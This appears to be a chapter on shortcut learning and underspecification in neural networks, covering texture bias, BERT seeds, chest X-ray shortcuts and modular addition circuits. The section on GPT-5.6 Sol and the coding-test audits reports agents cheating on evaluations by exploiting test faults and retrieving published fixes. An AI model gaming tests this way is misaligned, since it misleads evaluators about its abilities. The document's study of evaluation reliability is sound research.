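Style transfer applies the texture to the whole picture, including the background, so the elephant skin fills the frame and the cat's outline appears as faint lines within it. In psychologists' experiments with children, the texture stays inside the object. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) put Geirhos's pictures into triples like Ritter's and gradually faded the background to white.

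With the background intact, the standard ResNet-50 chose the shape match only 2% of the time, so switching to triples had not removed its preference for texture. As the background faded, every model chose shape more often. On a plain white background, ResNet-50 slightly preferred shape, and several newer models chose it 70–80% of the time. An untrained ResNet-50 with random weights also preferred shape quite strongly, perhaps because the probe and the shape match occupied exactly the same pixels. But all the models still preferred shape when Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions. The preference was weaker for unfamiliar shapes and textures, where trained models chose shape more often than untrained ones.

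Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected to the whole design. Besides the background problem, they pointed out that the "textures" often included colour and pieces of outline. The human participants had also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy.

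The researchers cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up smaller parts, such as an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges, and removed colour by turning the picture grey. Twenty people and a dozen networks classified 800 photographs under these conditions. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that each kept.

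| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept about 80% of its accuracy on images with little texture, but only 28% when the small parts were scrambled. Scrambling left the surfaces of the pieces untouched, so a network that relied on texture alone should still have recognised the objects. Burgert and colleagues conclude that older CNNs relied mainly on local shape.

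But a conflict test shows which cue a network follows when two cues disagree, while a removal test shows whether it can perform well without one of them. A network might do well without texture because shape is still there, yet follow texture when the two conflict. The removal results are therefore consistent with these networks calling the cat an elephant, but they count against the idea that the networks had learned only texture.

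The removal test has its own weaknesses, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. They measured that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, so the 80% figure may overstate how well networks do without it. Shuffling creates straight edges that ordinary photographs don't contain, and these could have caused part of the drop to 28%. Modern training recipes also include pictures with pieces cut out, which may prepare a network for shuffled ones.

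Even so, the two versions of ResNet-50 in the table have the same architecture and similar accuracy on the original photographs (95.4% with basic training and 93.1% with modern training), but one kept more than twice as much accuracy as the other after the finer shuffle. Training seems to matter more here than convolution. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) had already found that adding blur, noise and colour distortion to the training pictures substantially reduced texture bias, while random cropping increased it.

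The 2018 findings are therefore best read as a description of the networks of that time. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures, comes close to the human figures in every column. But not all newer designs have moved in that direction. The compact networks EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 kept only 24% and 22% of their accuracy after the finer shuffle.

### Counting shared mistakes

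All these tests need somebody to guess in advance which cue a network might use. A more general approach is to check whether two systems fail on the same items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call this error consistency. They measure it with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between people who rate the same things:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

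Here $c_{obs}$ is the share of items on which both systems are right or both are wrong, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the systems' accuracies, and $c_{exp}$ is the share we would expect if their errors were independent. The correction is necessary because two very accurate systems agree on most items regardless of how their errors are related.

Suppose two classifiers each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes were independent, the expected overlap, meaning the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If 15 of each classifier's 20 mistakes are on the same pictures, then both are wrong on 15 and each is wrong alone on 5, which leaves 75 that both get right. The observed overlap is 0.90 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. If they share only four mistakes, each is still 80% accurate, but the observed overlap is 0.68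 and kappa is zero.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to 16 CNNs and found that the networks' errors were more alike than different people's errors on line drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict pictures. This is some evidence against the idea that every network has its own strategy. The highest value, 0.793, was between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network of a different family. Agreement between networks and people was close to zero on two of these three kinds of picture.

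High consistency can't prove that two systems work the same way, since different algorithms can give the same outputs. Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. They aren't always necessary, because two people who answer by tossing coins have the same strategy and a kappa of about zero. This exception matters less for trained networks, most of which always give the same answer to the same input. Kappa also depends on the items in the test, sometimes heavily, as a set of language models shows.

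### One hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Developers adapted it to a particular task by adding a small classifier on top and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on that task. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, did this 100 times. Every run started from the same pre-trained weights and used the same examples, and only the classifier's starting weights and the order of the examples changed.

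The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. On held-out examples from MNLI, the dataset used for training, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also mostly made the same mistakes. Of 9,815 examples, all 100 models got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong. Any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. With an accuracy of about 84% each, this gives a kappa of at least 0.74, higher than in the worked example above. Someone with only these results would reasonably conclude that the 100 runs had learned the same thing.

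McCoy and Linzen had helped to build another dataset, HANS, to catch models that use crude rules instead of grammar. One such rule is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The rule works for "The judges heard the actors and left", which implies that the judges heard the actors, but it fails for the pairs below, where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The figures are the percentages of such pairs that the models got right.

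| Type of pair | Example | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. → The artists saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. → The author saw the judge. | 9 | 67 | 33 |
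| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. → The athlete saw the judge. | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. → The student stopped the doctor. | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Across all five types, when the second sentence did not follow from the first, the worst model was right 5% of the time and the best 55%. On the matching pairs in which the second sentence did follow, every model was right at least 93% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on both kinds of pair, so the best model was not guessing. The better models were telling the two kinds apart some of the time, while the worst nearly always answered that the second sentence followed.

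Some differences between training runs are luck with the test items. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each of two sizes of BERT on a different language task. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, which the paper estimates would fall to 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar examples, so most of the apparent variation was luck. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real. Luck may also explain some of the variation on Ritter's 50 triples, but it can't plausibly explain a range from 0% to 66%.

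*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites work by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the 100 models by whether low-loss paths connect their weights. Paths between groups passed through higher loss. The groups almost matched a division of the models by HANS score. According to the paper, the higher-scoring models used grammatical features, while the others did something close to checking which words appear, regardless of order.

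BERT is tiny by today's standards, and its trouble with "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't tell us what current language models can do. The variation between runs is harder to dismiss as outdated, because training a leading model 100 times would be far too expensive, and so we know little about how much a different seed would change it.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied underspecification, in which equally accurate models behave differently outside the test data. They apply the term to a whole training pipeline, meaning the architecture, data and training procedure together. If a pipeline is underspecified, the developer can't tell from the test score which kind of model it produced, and the outcome depends on something as arbitrary as the random seed.

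Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic rather than a neural network. The number of infected people, $I$, changes according to

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D}$$

where $N$ is the population, $S$ is the number of people who can still catch the disease, $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious on average. Early on, almost everybody can still catch it, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. The early data reveal this difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately.

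For instance, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$. The two models fit the first weeks equally well. In this kind of model, the share of the population infected at the peak is

$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}$$

which is about 30% for the first pair of values and 4.5% for the second. In a city of a million people, that is the difference between 300,000 and 45,000 people infected at once. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$. More early case counts would hardly help, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would.

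"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes networks retrained with the same pipeline but different seeds. Their test scores matched. Fifty ResNet-50s, for example, got 75.9% of ImageNet right, give or take 0.11 points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check a particular behaviour, such as coping with noisy pictures. They looked for large, patterned differences between the networks that the ordinary test score didn't predict. A uniform drop in scores would not have counted as underspecification. They report finding such differences in image recognition, medical imaging, language and predictions from health records.

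Simple models can have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a linear model that predicts the pressure inside a person's eye from their genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so each version used a different variant to represent the same group. All the versions were about equally accurate on British people like those in the training data. On people from other backgrounds, accuracy varied much more and was barely correlated with accuracy on British people (rank correlation 0.135).

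Retraining with a few dozen seeds samples only some of the models a pipeline could produce, so it can reveal underspecification but can't rule it out. It also compares only outputs, so it would miss differences in internal circuits between seeds if the networks gave the same outputs on every stress test.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the test and the intended use. As an example of such a conflict, they cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so a model that ignored them would have scored lower on the test, and retraining with another random seed won't solve that problem. When a pipeline is merely underspecified, a better model with the same score may be available, and the developer needs another test to find it.

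A developer who cared about swapped subjects and objects could have kept the BERT run that got 66% of those cases right, with almost no loss on MNLI. On passives, though, the best of the 100 runs got only 4% right. Handling passives correctly would not necessarily have lowered the MNLI score, since all the runs shared their pre-trained weights and training sentences and could have inherited the same weakness from either. But trying more seeds would probably not have fixed it.

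## High scores reached by shortcuts in chest X-rays and coding tests

The skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgeons' ink marks had learned a shortcut, a rule that succeeds on a test for reasons unrelated to the ability the test was meant to measure. The BERT models that treated a sentence as implied by another whenever it was made from the same words had also learned one. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* credits Geirhos and colleagues with formalising shortcut learning as the tendency of deep networks to rely on rules that work on benchmark data but fail when conditions change. In medicine, conditions change whenever a hospital uses a system trained on data from another hospital's patients.

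### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected chest X-rays from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*.

| Source | X-rays | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

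A convolutional network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.931 on held-out images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana, a hospital not used in training. The AUC is the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

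The pooled AUC of 0.931 was misleading even for the hospitals that supplied the training images. The AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's test images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The pooled figure can exceed both because it includes comparisons between images from different hospitals, and the network can rank many of those pairs correctly just by identifying where each image came from.

The rates in the table show how much knowing the hospital helps. In the pooled test set, about 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. If we draw one image of each kind, there is a 74% chance (0.92 × 0.80) that the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, in which case ranking by hospital gets the pair right. In another 25% of draws, both images come from the same hospital, and a tie counts as half. This gives an AUC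 of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for a rule that ignores the image and uses only the hospital's pneumonia rate.

A network can easily identify which hospital a chest X-ray came from. One that the researchers trained to do this correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 96% of Indiana's. It relied partly on the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

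This shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia detector used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
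|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on, and the worse they did on X-rays from Indiana. So the networks did use the hospital to make their predictions. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the figures from the training hospitals fit the same explanation and rest on far more cases.

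The hospital does help predict pneumonia, and doctors take base rates into account too, so someone who judges by results could defend the network's use of it. The original pooled network also did no worse in Indiana than networks trained on one hospital, which scored 0.725 and 0.756 there. But a doctor at Mount Sinai already knows which hospital her patient is in. The relevant score for her is 0.805, because 0.931 includes what the network gained by identifying the hospital.

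The problem also exists within a single hospital. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one department's files had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the images by hand.

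### COVID-19 and the letters on the film

Early in the pandemic, several teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. A network could therefore predict the diagnosis from any consistent difference between the sources. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, taken from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their networks did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

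The researchers considered other explanations. Simpler models showed the same drop, so excess complexity didn't cause it. The Spanish patients might have tested positive without visible signs in the lungs, but the drop remained when they counted only X-rays in which a radiologist had seen evidence of COVID-19.

To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the most influence on the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the markers for left and right, the edges of the image and the shoulders. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Four of these raised the odds by more than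 the marker did, and none lowered them by more. These figures come from one pair of images, so they show that a marker can decide the output, but not how often it does.

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. They measured the half of that performance that disappeared in Spain. They also showed that some possible shortcuts, such as the patient's sex and position, work in both places, but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance these explain, so I treat "a minority" as a reasonable guess.

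### Newer medical models

Current medical models are larger, and many learn from X-rays together with doctors' written reports, but some still seem to use shortcuts. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, used an image generator to add one disease at a time to X-rays of healthy patients, then ran four existing models on the edited images. Two were foundation models, which developers train broadly and adapt to many tasks. In all four, adding one disease shifted the predictions for every other disease in the test. For instance, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted probability of a hernia. The models may partly be detecting that a patient is generally ill.

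The generator often enlarged the heart by mistake when prompted for a different disease (in 35–50% of cases for most diseases), so some of the increase in heart-disease predictions was probably correct. The hernia predictions are harder to explain this way.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, studied the detection of collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. An earlier network had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. For MedCLIP, a model trained on images and text, the figures were 0.840 and 0.812. The team also trained probes on MedCLIP's layers and found patterns of confidence that fit a drain shortcut. This evidence is fairly weak, because MedCLIP's gap is small and the drain labels were unreliable. Of five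 images that the team checked by eye, three contained a drain that the labels had missed.

Probes can also detect information that a model hardly uses. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives an example from UNI, a model for microscope slides. Removing most of the information about the hospital from UNI's features cut the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Networks can also infer a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which doctors can't do, but diagnostic networks may make little or no use of this information, according to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026).

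### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

An X-ray classifier learns its shortcuts in training, but an agent, a language model that runs commands and edits files to complete a task, can also find new ones during the test. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

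METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. By default, METR counts runs with cheating as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding those runs gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

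An invented example shows how the same runs can give such different answers. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a set of long tasks. It succeeds by permitted means in three, succeeds by cheating in four and fails in three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 3 in 10, so these tasks are beyond the model's time horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 7 in 10, so the horizon is longer than these tasks. If the evaluator excludes the four cheating runs, the rate is 3 in 6, so the horizon equals the length of these tasks.

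The 11.3-hour figure reflects what GPT-5.6 Sol completed within the rules. It may understate what the model could do, because the model might have been able to solve some tasks properly even though it cheated on them. The 270-hour figure reflects how often the model passed by any means. The 71-hour figure, which excludes runs with cheating, would be a fair estimate of ability if cheating were equally likely on every task, but excluding those runs left no data for several of the informative long tasks.

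To choose among these figures, METR had to know how the model had passed each task. A proper solution and a successful cheat get the same pass mark, so an evaluator has to examine what the model did along the way. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text it generates while working. Any cheating that METR missed would have counted as a real success and raised the 11.3-hour figure. The text and commands an agent produces record its steps but don't reveal the network's internal mechanism, and an X-ray classifier leaves no such record.

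METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the general trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Two audits of coding tests

Benchmarks can also pass incorrect solutions or fail correct ones. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, and passes if its repair satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and removed the faulty ones.

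OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one problem's tests checked for a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

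The audit also found that models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. This made the faulty tests a bigger problem, because a model that remembers the published repair can pass a test that demands a name missing from the description, which a good programmer would usually fail. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve as written. The fact that models could recite some answers doesn't show how many passes depended on memory, and OpenAI did not estimate this.

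OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An audit by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

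The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so loose that an incomplete repair passes. A model may pass others by making a lucky guess or remembering the answer.

Models could also look up the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, the coding company Cursor found that one model, Claude Opus 4.8, retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor blocked the histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. These figures are second-hand and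 come from companies with products to sell. If they are right, the model could solve most of the tasks it had been looking up, so using a shortcut is poor evidence that a model can't solve a task without it.

### What a better test fixes

Better tests are part of the remedy. Blocking access to the project histories keeps models from finding answers there, and a test at a new hospital exposes any rule that works only at the old one. Balancing the pneumonia rates almost eliminated the gap between the home and Indiana scores (0.739 and 0.732). *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small detectors for particular cues, such as the sharpness or contrast of an image. These detectors could tell positive from negative cases in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

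But evaluators can only balance, block or swap cues they have thought of, and some cues are very hard to think of. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes classifiers for Alzheimer's disease that use signs of sex and race in brain scans, even when people can't see those signs. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro were both attempts at a better test by people who knew what had gone wrong before.

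Fixing one shortcut can also introduce another. Cooke and colleagues retrained a network on their edited X-rays, and it largely stopped treating one disease as a sign of the others. But each edited image had only one added disease, and the retrained network tended to underestimate a second disease when one was already present.

The main exception is a test in new conditions, which can catch a shortcut that nobody has thought of. If the score drops, something is wrong, even if the evaluator doesn't know what. The test only works if the shortcut fails in the new conditions. Networks trained on images from the Valencia region did just as badly when tested on the other dataset, although DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Valencia data to contain fewer shortcuts because its positive and negative cases came from the same area.

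Some shortcuts work wherever a network is tested. Hospitals worldwide treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so a network that detects drains could pass a test at every one of them. But it would miss patients who arrive in the emergency department with a collapsed lung, because they don't have a drain yet. An evaluator who thinks of this can score the images without drains separately.

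## Two algorithms for modular addition, read from the weights

Modular addition has so few possible inputs that researchers can test a network on all of them, which is impossible for a task like reading X-rays. No untested inputs then remain on which rival methods could give different answers. The mechanisms that networks learn for modular addition are also among the most thoroughly worked out. Researchers have described two methods that both give the correct answer for every input, and they disagree about whether the two are really different.

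### Sums on a 113-hour clock

In modular addition, the sum starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, nine hours after 5 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 5 + 9 = 2 when the modulus is 12. The 12 at the top of the clock counts as 0.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. A transformer is the type of network behind current language models. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its attention layers mix the embeddings of different tokens in proportions that depend on the tokens. The main network had one attention layer, followed by 512 ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. It computed a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and its answer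 was the one with the highest score. Each input number was an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not encode that 6 comes after 5.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the test sums, as a stored table of answers would. Its test accuracy was still poor after 5,000 epochs (passes through the training data), but rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) had first reported this kind of delayed improvement, which they called grokking.

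### The clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds numbers by rotation. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, let $w = 2\pi k/p$, where $p$ is the modulus. The embedding places each number $a$ at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ on a circle. With $k = 1$ the numbers sit in order around the circle, like the hours on a clock, and with $k = 5$ each number is five places further round than the one before.

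Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. The total is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network has only the coordinates of the points, but it can get the coordinates of the total by multiplying them:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

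It then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

This score is 1 when $c$ is correct and lower otherwise. For 5 + 9, the answer 2 scores 1, the answer 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 hours and a single frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answers would get 0.998, barely less than the correct answer's 1. The network therefore added up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is too high by eight scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, that answer's total is 1.4, while the correct answer's is 5.

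The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that modular addition suits this method because a few shared waves can represent the whole addition table without storing each entry. It also cautions that a network need not follow the formula literally. Nanda and colleagues therefore had to show that their network came close to doing so.

In 433 of the 512 units, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the unit's activations. Replacing those activations with values from the fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not change accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much worse, whereas removing everything else reduced it by 70%. This last result is the most persuasive, because deleting everything outside the five frequencies should have done some harm if the network had also depended on some other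 process.

Those five numbers are not special. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a simpler network on a 23-hour clock and found that each unit settled on one frequency. In their mathematical analysis, frequencies compete within each unit, and the one that usually wins starts out strongest and best aligned between the unit's incoming and outgoing weights. The random seed therefore determines which frequency each unit learns, because it sets the starting weights.

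### Changes before the test score moves

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final mechanism, they looked for early signs of it in copies of the network saved during training. They used two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in performance. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when the five frequencies are removed. Removing them should barely affect a network that has memorised its answers, because a stored table is spread over all frequencies, but it should greatly increase the loss of a network that uses the clock algorithm.

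| Epochs | Training and test loss | Progress measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Excluded loss levels off, restricted loss keeps falling |

For 8,000 epochs, the network was moving from memorised answers to the clock algorithm, but the ordinary loss curves did not reveal this. Test accuracy jumped only at the end, when the network removed what it had memorised. Nanda and colleagues attribute both changes to weight decay, the penalty on large weights, because the clock algorithm can fit the data with smaller weights than a memorised table needs. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation, which supports this explanation. With enough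 training data, the training and test losses fell together, without a delay.

He and colleagues also divide the process into three stages, one of memorisation followed by two of generalisation. The clock algorithm explains what happened in these networks, but it does not explain grokking in general. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks. They attribute grokking to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the size of the weights. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking even in linear regression, which has no hidden units where a circuit could form.

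*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, calls grokking the setting in which researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely, but notes that these measures usually come from an analysis of the finished mechanism. Nanda and colleagues could compute restricted loss at epoch 2,000 only because they had already seen which frequencies the network used at the end of training. They also could not predict when the jump would come.

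### The pizza algorithm

The clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates of $a$ by coordinates of $b$. Attention can do this because it multiplies embeddings by proportions that depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer whose attention was fixed, so that it always mixed the two numbers in the same proportions. Such a network can add the two embeddings but can't easily multiply them, yet it still learned modular addition.

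This network also placed the numbers on circles, but it then took the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\cos wa + \cos wb,\ \sin wa + \sin wb\right) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The bracket on the right depends only on the sum $a+b$ and gives the direction of the average, while the factor in front depends on the difference $a-b$ and gives the average's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 1, 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 all make 2, and their averages all lie on the line that joins 1 o'clock to 7 o'clock. Each answer has its own line through the centre, and the lines divide the disc into slices like a pizza. To find the answer, the network has to determine which slice the average is in.

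The average for 1 + 1 is towards 1 o'clock and the average for 5 + 9 is towards 7, so the network must treat the two ends of a line alike. Absolute values do this, and two ReLU units can compute one, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The rest depends on a convenient approximation, $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. If the average has coordinates $(x, y)$, then

$$|x| - |y| \approx \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b)$$

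The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives $\sin w(a+b)$ with the same factor in front. The network can then score each answer as the clock algorithm does:

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The approximation is rough. At 22.5 degrees it gives 0.54, while the true value is 0.71. Trained networks do better by combining more terms. Zhong and colleagues examined the weights of a related network without attention and found 44 units doing this for a single circle. The units' combined output was very close to a pure cosine.

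### When the two points are opposite

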